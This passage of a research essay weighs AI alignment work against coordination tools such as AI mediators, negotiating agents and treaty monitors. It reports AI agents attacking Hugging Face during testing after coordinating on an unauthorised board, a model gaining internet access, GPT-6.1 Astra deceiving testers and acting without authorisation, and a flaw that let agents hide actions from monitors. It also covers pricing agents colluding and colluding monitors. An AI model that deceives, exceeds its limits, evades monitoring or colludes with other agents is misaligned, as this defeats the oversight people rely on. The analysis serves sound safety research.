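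No one has established that the method works for large groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two more stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. An ordinary chatbot may be a poor substitute for this method, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise public deliberations.

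### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. A public website called Habermolt removes most of that work by giving each user an AI agent that takes part for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion, proposes statements and ranks everyone's proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to choose a winning statement from these rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has done.

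In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed 140 discussions on the site and found that the agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. The agents may have been giving the language model's usual answer more than their users' views.

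Users either rarely noticed their agents' errors or rarely cared about them. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight ever revised one. This makes the errors more serious, because the site relies on users to catch them.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a final statement. The site's own method scored highest for representing the participants but poorly for being specific enough to act on, with 2.2 out of 5 from one AI judge and 1.5 from another. Asking a single model to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't do well on both counts, but their two judges disagreed about this, and the researchers did not ask the users. One judge rated the specific statement as more representative of the participants' views than an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, and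 the other in 87 per cent.

*Agora* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how real interviewees would respond to a proposed policy. The user decides what to change in the policy, and can practise revising it until more of the interviewees are predicted to support it.

### Searching for a deal

Unlike a group statement, which can stay vague, a deal has to settle who gets what. Mediators look for trades in which each side gives up something it values less than the other side does. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment in which a buyer and a seller argued over a basketball jersey, after each had posted a bad review of the other. Each side divided 100 points among its aims. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a full refund and 14 to keeping its review of the seller online. The average seller gave about 39 to paying no refund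 and 30 to having that review removed.

| Deal on these two issues | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half refund, and the buyer's review stays | 42.5 | 19.5 |
| Full refund, and the buyer removes the review | 57 | 30 |

Both sides do better with the second deal, but two angry people may never find it.

The experiment had 164 human sellers. An AI model always played the buyer, and each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Sellers also expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke, according to a model that rated their messages. There was weaker evidence that the AI helped the two sides find more joint value when their priorities differed most.

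| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the results are compatible with the AI mediator cutting failures by about 25 percentage points or raising them by about 11, compared with no mediator. The human mediators were novices from an online platform, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with professionals.

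Hale and Gratch also gave the mediator both sides' point scores, which real negotiators might hide or falsify. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proven limit on voluntary bargains applies to AI mediators as much as to auctions. Making the mediator more intelligent doesn't remove that limit, but giving it reliable information about how much one of the parties would give up in a deal could.

### When one side has the stronger model

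If AI agents bargain for people, a better agent may simply win its owner a larger share. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 with a marketplace for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each employee had a $100 budget, and a Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then did all the haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and that the employees exchanged the actual goods.

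Without telling participants, Anthropic ran a parallel test in which some had its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average deal in the main marketplace, which was about $22. People with the weaker model generally didn't notice their disadvantage.

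*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently got more out of weaker ones in simulated negotiations. Two leading models can also be unevenly matched. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Pro bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and took 54 per cent of the gains as buyer and 57 per cent as seller. But GPT-5.2 did even worse as buyer against a copy of itself, taking only 38 per cent, so a model's results against one opponent don't reliably predict its results against another.

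Rival states would probably notice what Anthropic's employees missed, and a state that expected to have the weaker agent might refuse to use one. A neutral mediator would avoid this problem if the states could agree on whose model to trust.

Winning a larger share of a deal is also different from finding a deal that is better for both sides. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to improve the outcome. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring the agents to spell out a trade before each offer made them look more strategic without making the deals more efficient. Earlier, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models mostly ignored their own bargaining position, so sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices. Newer models may have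 overcome some of these weaknesses.

### Forethought's proposals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The paper recommends deliberately speeding up particular uses of AI that would reduce extreme risks. For coordination, it proposes automated negotiation, AI systems that verify treaties, and structured transparency, which lets a monitor check for specific dangers without exposing everything else. Its suggested methods include collecting specialised training data, writing performance tests, and persuading companies to reserve computing power for these uses. Results from *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of this kind, show that models which concede quickly reach deals in fewer rounds but gain less from them.

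Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* followed in 2026 with six designs, roughly in order of how achievable they are.

| Design | What it would do | How far it has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people and propose decisions they can all live with | Researchers have tested the Habermas Machine in small groups, and Habermolt is open to the public |
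| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator | Delegates have traded real goods, and an AI mediator has handled simulated disputes |
| Easy arbitration | Settle disputes over contracts cheaply | Models can do basic versions of most steps, but nobody can yet verify that they are neutral enough |
| Background networking | Introduce people who would gain from working together | Current models seem good enough, but protecting privacy is hard |
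| Transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its confidential records | The core analysis is feasible now, but wider access to records may need new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets | Forethought considers it technically difficult and suggests starting with prototypes |

Confidential monitoring would matter most for an agreement to slow AI development. Two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would go through all of one organisation's data and request anything that seemed missing. It would then report its answers to both organisations, along with how confident it was that nobody had misled it. The operators would delete the data. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, as with the AI code reviewer Scher describes.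 Forethought suggests practising on legal and financial audits, where a mistake would do less damage.

The same technology could help conspirators and cartels, and Forethought therefore recommends developing only carefully chosen versions.

### Whether later AI systems will supply these tools anyway

Someone who puts alignment first can agree that all these tools would be useful and still see no need to work on them now. Once AI systems are capable and reliably do what their users want, people can ask them to build a mediator or draft a treaty. Kosoy similarly suggests that the owner of an uncooperative AI system could ask it to design a cooperative one. Forethought partly agrees, as it expects some current work to become obsolete and sees a case for leaving tasks that AI will soon do cheaply.

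Progress since 2023 gives the argument some support. The Habermas Machine used models trained on data from 2,110 people, but three years later Low and colleagues could run Habermolt on an off-the-shelf Google model. Some of the tools also depend on alignment research. For example, an AI delegate has to pursue its owner's real interests, and Forethought considers this an unsolved problem because a model may instead say whatever pleases its owner in the short term.

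General progress doesn't produce every tool at the same speed. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster facilitation and negotiation, while tools for diplomacy and society-wide decisions lag behind. It expects less commercial support for confidential monitoring, which is expensive to develop and benefits many people who wouldn't pay for it.

AI companies have paid for some public tools, though their choices may reflect their own interests. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggested that alternatives might have to come from outside the technology industry.

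Critch objects to waiting on the grounds that people who leave social choice to future AI systems won't be able to tell whether the systems' answers are reasonable. Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents, and Anthropic's employees didn't notice when a weaker agent cost them money. These cases suggest that people are bad at supervising AI that acts for them, even in simple matters.

But social choice theory would solve only part of this problem. Suppose three of five people prefer statement X and two prefer Y, but the Habermas Machine wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers Y. Y then wins the simulated election by three to two. An expert in voting rules who recounted the predicted votes would find no mistake. Someone would have to ask the voters or examine the model that predicted their rankings, which is a task for alignment and interpretability research. Critch's answer is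 a good reason to keep training people in the theory, but it doesn't mean they have to build every tool before better AI arrives.

Forethought argues that when AI is improving quickly, a few months may determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. It thinks special effort might speed up the most fashionable applications by only weeks or months, but others by many months or even years.

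The Habermas Machine provides some evidence that such a lead is possible. Its specialised model, built on an older and smaller language model called Chinchilla, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model that Google released in 2024. The virtual assembly had used the specialised system in spring 2023, so its training data seem to have given the team a lead of most of a year. This is a single comparison by the system's own developers, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* similarly found that a small model trained to judge summaries of deliberations did so more reliably than general models.

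Finishing a tool early helps only if institutions adopt it in time. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 48 months, and a tool would be ready in month 30 without special effort. If people can use the tool immediately, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that it will be ready before the danger arrives. Finishing it six months earlier raises this to 50 per cent. But if institutions take three years to adopt it, it comes into use in month 66, or in month 60 with the earlier finish, and in either case the danger will already have arrived.

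The record so far looks closer to the second case. More than three years after the virtual assembly, there is no published case of a government using the Habermas Machine to make a decision, although the models it would need have become much better and easier to obtain. For facilitation, a researcher would probably gain more time by running trials with a willing institution than by improving the model. Confidential monitoring needs both kinds of work, since the technology isn't ready and rival governments would want to test it themselves before relying on it.

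## Harm that either kind of research may do

A technique can do harm even if it works as intended. Critch thinks progress on alignment lets companies release powerful AI systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to prepare for them. Coordination research could help people who want to fix prices or seize power, because they also need to reach agreements and keep them.

### Two rules for releasing an AI system

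Critch made this charge against alignment research in his 2020 post. In the comments, he explained that reliability matters so much in a company's decision to release a system that he treats it as the only factor. On this view, companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better alignment techniques lead to an earlier release without making the released system more reliable.

For example, a company might rate its system's reliability at 60 points and plan to release it at 90. Its own work would add 2 points a month, so the system would reach 90 in 15 months. If alignment researchers elsewhere published methods that added another point a month, it would get there in 10. Users would get an equally reliable system, but governments would have five fewer months before its release.

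Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. In his example, a company releases a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 150, and speed starts at 30 and rises by 2 points a month. Without the extra research, the company again releases the system in month 15 with a reliability of 90. With the research, the sum rises by 5 points a month instead of 4, so the company releases the system in month 12 with a reliability of 96.

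| Extra research | Critch's rule: month of release / reliability | Christiano's rule: month of release / reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 / 90 | 15 / 90 |
| Adds 1 point a month to reliability | 10 / 90 | 12 / 96 |
| Adds 1 point a month to speed | 15 / 90 | 12 / 84 |

Even under Christiano's rule, the alignment research leaves governments with three fewer months. A treaty that takes 11 months to negotiate would be ready before release under his rule but not under Critch's. But if the points stand for the percentage of tasks on which the system does what its user wants, the research also cuts failures from 10 in 100 to 4. Alignment researchers might not gain governments any time by holding back, because under Christiano's rule extra work on speed alone would also bring release forward to month 12, with a reliability of only 84.

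Christiano pointed out that Critch's rule fits badly with the Production Web, where boards choose less faithful systems because they are more productive. Critch replied that companies require a minimum level of reliability but don't try to maximise reliability. By default, he expected that minimum to be whatever gives each owner a competitive advantage, which may be much less than humanity needs to survive. Above the minimum, companies can compete on productivity, as they do in the Production Web.

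If the minimum is the problem, alignment research might help to raise it. One commenter used Critch's own argument about governance demands to suggest that better techniques could legitimise a demand that companies not sell systems that do things nobody wants. In the example, suppose a regulator sees that the new methods work and requires a reliability of 96. The company then releases its system in month 12, as it would under Christiano's rule. Without the new methods, it would need 18 months to comply and would have a better excuse for opposing the requirement.

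### How competition can use up a gain in safety

Companies can also respond to safer techniques by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a 2022 model of this by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues. Similarly, people who wear seat belts may drive less carefully. That usually cancels part of the benefit, but added risk-taking by competing AI companies could cancel all the benefit of safer techniques.

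For example, suppose two rival companies each accept a 4 per cent risk of a serious accident. A breakthrough halves the risk at any given level of performance, so their existing designs now carry a 2 per cent risk. Each company can then build a more powerful system until the risk is back to 4 per cent, and each has a reason to do so if it expects its rival to. But if both are already building the most powerful systems they practically can, the risk stays at 2 per cent.

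Small safety improvements most reliably reduce risk when companies are careless, because careless companies are already pushing performance to its limit. In the model, an improvement can increase total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

A more recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a more favourable result. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises as safety techniques improve, and if the leading firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are tied can't sustain restraint. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep development in step with safety techniques. At intermediate levels of risk, either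 outcome is possible.

In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, presumably because a firm that waits for safety gives up less. This counts against Critch's charge. But firms also have more reason for restraint when going beyond the threshold is more dangerous, so research that only made such a disaster less likely would encourage racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this kind of restraint is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's capabilities.

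*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an online post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes nearly the opposite criticism to Critch's. It argues that cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them and take the lead. The post recommends spending more on policy work so that every company has to meet the same standards. It describes the claim that caution slows a company down as perhaps its weakest premise. It also concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, but argues that we shouldn't expect this to last.

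Each charge may be right about a different kind of research. A company has a reason to wait if a test exposes deception in its model, but it can go ahead if a training method removes the deception.

### The pauses and the cancelled release of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly paused work because of safety findings, and Anthropic also paused some of its training. The first of OpenAI's pauses followed the July attack in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

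| Finding at OpenAI | What it stopped | What it continued or did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's possible hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Continued smaller training runs and work on products |
| A research model that gained limited internet access in September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed training on 1 October |
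| Deception and unauthorised actions by GPT-6.1 Astra in tests | The release planned for October | Kept the base model for further training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the largest run would stay on hold until smaller ones had given more evidence of alignment. The new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that the pause was only partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the date when training resumed after the September pause.

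GPT-6.1 Astra is the most useful case for comparing the two release rules. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also didn't reliably stay within its instructions or tell users clearly what it had done. OpenAI decided that the improvement didn't make up for these failures. That decision looks more like applying Critch's minimum standard than adding up a total in which strengths can offset weaknesses.

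The evidence isn't decisive, because under Christiano's rule the improvement may have been too small. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, using the language of both rules. Jain said with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

A minimum standard does not prove Critch's charge either, because we don't know what would have happened if alignment techniques had been better. OpenAI might have fixed the faults and released the model in October, which would support Critch on timing. But the model might then have been well above the minimum, which would support Christiano on quality. Safety tests also caused the delay that better alignment techniques might have shortened, so in this case two kinds of safety research might have had opposite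 effects on the release date.

The cases also show that a company can change its own minimum safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face attack. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A company that can raise its standard alone can also lower it, perhaps when a rival gets ahead. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. The experiment was a simplified game, and executives may behave differently.

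OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, so competition didn't prevent the decision. But OpenAI was also under pressure to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing later that week on rogue AI agents and a Florida lawsuit that sought to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. It is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

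Public reports are also a biased sample, because companies have more reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety than that they released one despite a known weakness. Critch and Christiano never resolved their disagreement about release dates, partly because companies keep much of the relevant information confidential.

The pauses were too short to help much with treaties in any case. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) suggests one reason a company might not pause alone for long. In its model, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals do too. If they can't properly observe whether rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition.

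Both release rules also leave out the danger a model can pose before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when customers had no access to the model. Delaying a release doesn't protect anyone from a system that can already escape its test environment. Alignment techniques that work during training may protect people before release, even if they also bring the release date forward.

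### Tools for conspirators and extortionists

Coordination tools can do harm because a group may succeed at other people's expense. Forethought recommends several of these tools but warns that small cliques could use some of them to gain and keep power.

Suppose five ministers would like to cancel an election. Each will join the plot only if the other four do, and none dares to ask because a loyal colleague might expose them. A confidential matching service could solve their problem by revealing their names to each other only if all five sign up, but their distrust of each other was protecting everyone else. The same service could help five ministers who want to stop a president from cancelling an election, and its designers can't easily provide one use without the other.

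Binding commitments create a different danger by making threats believable. Suppose company A has stolen company B's secrets and demands 3 units to keep them private. Publishing them would cost B 10 units and A 2 units. If B refuses to pay, A gains nothing by publishing, so B can ignore the threat. But if A gives the secrets to an AI agent that nobody can call off and that will publish them unless B pays, B does better by paying.

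| What happens | A's result | B's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doesn't commit, and B refuses | 0 | 0 |
| A commits to publishing, and B pays | +3 | −3 |
| A commits to publishing, and B has committed never to pay | −2 | −10 |

B might prevent the threat if it is the first to commit and publicly vows never to pay, so each company has a reason to commit before the other. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, they get the worst result in the table. Forethought warns of such a race, in which parties try to extort others by credibly threatening harm. Yet the Careful and Fast developers would also need an agent that nobody can call off if they were to promise each other a long test period.

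Forethought's other concern is that people may lock in important choices before they are wise enough to make them well. Suppose governments have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right limit on AI training today, and would have a 90 per cent chance after two years of study. Adopting a permanent limit now would restrain training two years sooner, but would raise the chance of being stuck with the wrong limit from 10 to 40 per cent. A limit that expires after two years would avoid this, but the parties may fail to renew it.

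Automatic enforcement makes the problem worse because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. The DAO's members could reverse most of the damage from the 2016 theft only because enough people were willing to override what the code had done. If a treaty were enforced by hardware that nobody could override, its members could not correct a mistake this way.

### Problems that arrive sooner

Christiano points out that better cooperation also hastens future problems. This applies even when everyone uses coordination tools honestly, because people cause most of those problems. Two AI companies that learn to trust each other might share safety findings, but they might also pool their chips and build a more powerful system than either could alone.

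Whether this does harm depends on which process speeds up more. Suppose a dangerous technology is 60 months away and society needs 50 months to prepare, leaving ten months to spare.

| Effect of better cooperation | Danger arrives | Society is ready | Time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Month 60 | Month 50 | 10 months |
| Development 10% faster, preparation 25% faster | Month 54.5 | Month 40 | 14.5 months |
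| Development 25% faster, preparation 10% faster | Month 48 | Month 45.5 | 2.5 months |

These figures, which are also illustrative, show how Critch's charge against alignment research applies in much the same way to coordination research. Either can bring a danger closer while improving the response to it. Research on verifying a training limit probably speeds up preparation more than development, but a general tool for business negotiations could easily speed up development more.

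Critch agreed with Christiano's view but added that some beliefs about cooperation are self-fulfilling, like the fear that starts a bank run. If two rivals each become convinced that the other will cheat, both may cheat. Critch suspected that making beliefs more accurate in ways that favour this outcome might be worse than not improving them at all. For example, a forecasting tool that estimates for each government how likely the other is to break a treaty could help end the treaty.

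### Collusion among AI agents

AI systems may also learn to cooperate with each other against people, which was one of Critch's worries about MARL. He feared that people might gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster.

Economists have studied a mild form of this in simulated markets. Suppose two sellers each make a small profit if both charge €7 and a larger one if both charge €9. At €9, either could win the other's customers by charging €8, so a lasting high price requires some way to punish undercutting. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs could find a way to do this without exchanging messages. The programs kept prices above the competitive level, and if one cut its price, the other did the same for a while before both gradually raised their prices again. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in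 2024 that pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices, although nobody had told them to collude.

These simulations had few sellers and simple rules, so they don't establish how often collusion happens in real markets. But they do show why researchers can't easily tell cooperation from collusion by looking at the agents' skills. The programs rewarded restraint and punished cheating, as the parties to a good treaty would, but their behavior counts as collusion because it made customers pay more.

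The Hugging Face attack is more alarming because it happened outside a simulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test would score them, so the attack isn't evidence that they were hostile to people, but it does show that many agents can work together to get around limits that people set.

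Kosoy noted in 2020 that if AI systems are poorly aligned with their users, it may be better for them to coordinate badly. Automated monitoring illustrates why. OpenAI's new system uses several stages of automated checks and escalates suspicious behaviour to more powerful AI investigators. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If they can agree to ignore the same actions, three monitors are no better than one, and together they may miss far more than 10 per cent.

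Evaluators have already found weaknesses that agents could use to avoid monitoring. According to The Straits Times, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

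Research on cooperation among AI agents doesn't remove this danger by itself. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out an agenda for the field, takes the agents' basic preferences as given and largely leaves getting them right to alignment researchers. A method that helps well-aligned agents cooperate may therefore work just as well for badly aligned ones. This is a reason to want progress on alignment first, or at least at the same time.

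Kosoy also thought that any sufficiently capable AI system might be good at coordination automatically. If so, holding back the research wouldn't stop badly aligned systems from colluding, and people would know less about how they do it. Her concern applies much less to research that helps people coordinate. A fairer voting rule for a town budget gives AI agents no new way to conspire, but AI delegates that bargain for their owners might well learn skills they could use against them.

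### Favouring the useful capabilities

Researchers can respond to these dangers by trying to advance useful capabilities ahead of harmful ones, an approach often called differential progress. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin proposed a version for cooperation among AI systems in a seminar described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They argued that the foundation should favour skills that robustly make society better off over those that are dangerously easy to misuse. Understanding another party, for example, makes it easier to reach a deal with them but also to deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises also helps people make threats.

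*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the field's founding agenda, warns that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce or compete. *Cooperative AI*, an online post by a newcomer to the field, replies that other researchers are developing these capabilities anyway, so people in the field should study them as they emerge and steer them towards beneficial uses. This is a good defence of research on existing skills, but a weaker defence of research that adds new ones.

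To favour one skill over another, researchers have to compare the skills' effects across different situations. Suppose they test two skills in simulations and measure how much each changes the total benefit to everyone.

| Skill | Both sides want a deal | One side can threaten the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making binding commitments | +4 | −6 |
| Checking what the other side has done | +3 | 0 |

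If one side can threaten the other in 10 per cent of real situations, commitments do more good on average than checking (3.0 against 2.7). At 20 per cent, checking does more good (2.4 against 2.0). The ranking changes at about 14 per cent, so choosing between them requires an estimate of how common threats will be, even if the measurements in the simulations are perfect. A cautious funder might prefer checking anyway because it never does harm in this example. In practice it may do harm, since a government could use some monitoring devices against its own citizens.

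Context also makes an agent's general tendencies hard to classify as helpful or harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness. An agent that punishes cheating may keep others honest, but it may start a conflict if it mistakes an accident for cheating. The foundation distinguishes propensities, or what a system tends to do, from capabilities, or what it can do. A safety test would have to examine both, because a system that usually cooperates may still be very good at extortion.

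Nobody appears to have shown that differential progress in cooperative AI has succeeded. Clifton and Martin described their work on measurement as early-stage. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation still asks how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed separately, and it seeks measures that can distinguish good uses of a capability from bad ones.

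Governments could apply the same idea to AI as a whole. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that an international project limit only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage the most helpful ones. The project could award prizes, promise in advance to buy access to systems with certain capabilities, or build those systems itself. This would leave people with better tools for dealing with rapid change than a complete ban would. Forethought also points out that people can often speed up a useful application on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

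A purchase promise needs a test of whether a system has the desired capability. If the test for a treaty-drafting assistant counted only the number of deals, a system could score well by bullying weaker parties into signing. The buyer would also have to check whether the deals made both sides better off and how they affected people outside them. Any effects the test left out could get worse while the scores improved.

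## How to compare the value of one more researcher

Alignment and coordination researchers both work on serious problems, and either may do some harm. A young computer scientist choosing between the fields needs to estimate how much good she would do in each, given the people already working there.

### Six criteria

People who make this comparison use some mix of six criteria:

- size of the risk: how much danger would disappear if the field solved its problem completely
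- tractability: how much of the problem extra effort would solve
- neglectedness: how little effort the problem gets now, and therefore how much one person adds
- side effects: what the research does apart from its purpose, such as bringing forward the release of powerful systems
- what the researcher learns: skills and understanding she can use later, perhaps in another field
- personal fit: how productive this particular person would be at this particular work

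Size, tractability and neglectedness multiply together. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Larger field | Smaller field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk that a complete solution would remove | 10 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Share of the problem that 1 per cent more effort would solve | 0.2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| People already working on it | 500 | 20 |
| Effort that one more person adds | 0.2 per cent | 5 per cent |
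| Risk that one more person removes | 0.004 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

One more person does five times as much good in the smaller field, although its problem is less than half as big and harder to solve. If that field grew to 100 people and nothing else changed, its advantage would disappear.

The comparison should also add good side effects and subtract bad ones. If her work in the smaller field also gave conspirators a tool that added 0.01 points of risk, that would cancel half of the benefit. Personal fit multiplies the result, so if she would be six times as productive in the larger field, she would remove 0.024 points of risk there and should choose it. What she learns adds value later, so a year spent only on learning is worthwhile if it makes her more than 10 per cent more productive over the following ten years.

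For coordination research, tractability has to include the chance that an institution will adopt the result. Kidney exchanges and towns setting budgets have adopted such results, but rivals with a lot to lose are much less likely to. If the chance is one in ten, her expected contribution in the smaller field falls from 0.02 points to 0.002, half of what she could do in the larger one. Alignment techniques also need adopters, but a company can adopt them alone and often gets a better product by doing so.

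A field's neglectedness matters because it helps us estimate what one more researcher would add. Someone who has already estimated that directly can easily count neglectedness twice by also favoring the field for being small. A field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it.

### Critch's scores

In his 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing research areas out of 10 on several of these criteria.

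| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
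| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Helpfulness depends on what products and services the research is likely to lead to, and whether those would make existential safety more likely. Critch doesn't assume that people will use the results only for safety, so the score includes side effects. This is partly why preference learning, which he expected companies to use mainly for selling things, scores so low.

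Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from an area, and it can differ a lot from helpfulness. Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness, because a better understanding of how agents make decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people. But it gets 8 for educational value, the highest in the table, because Critch thinks it is the most useful area for questioning faulty assumptions about safety. He recommends applying its insights to areas such as interpretability and computational social choice. Accountability gets 8 for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value, because there was so little technical work to learn from. Keeping the two scores separate lets students tell which areas to study for a while and which to make a career of.

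Critch defines an area's neglect as how far its technical progress falls short of what he thinks is necessary, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. He keeps neglect separate from usefulness because a very useful area may already have plenty of people working on it, and an area with few people may be of little use. He gives preference learning a neglect score of 1 for 2020 because the advertising industry has always needed it.

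He found human-robot interaction hard to score for neglect. The field was already established, but he gave it 4 because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move into it eventually. He said he would have given it 3 for readers who hoped to have a big influence on a small field. The right score therefore depends partly on how the reader plans to use it.

Critch doesn't combine his scores into a ranking, but if you multiply helpfulness by neglect in 2020, accountability comes first with 56, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35, while preference learning gets 1. With his forecasts for 2030, accountability is still first with 40 and social choice is second with 28, but interpretability falls to joint fifth with 16. The scores are too rough for small differences to mean much, but they suggest that advice from 2020 could be out of date by now even if all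 of Critch's scores and forecasts were right.

### Why interpretability counts on both sides

Critch puts interpretability in the same category as preference learning, but gives it his joint-highest score for helpfulness. He expects it to make treaties easier, make developers more accountable, and stop them from misjudging their own systems. The last of these is usually what people want from alignment research. A researcher who finds a way to read a model's intentions may not know which of these uses will matter most.

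So alignment and coordination are not entirely competing options. Critch has a low opinion of alignment research, but not of everything alignment researchers do, and someone who agrees with him about treaties might still join an interpretability team at an AI company.

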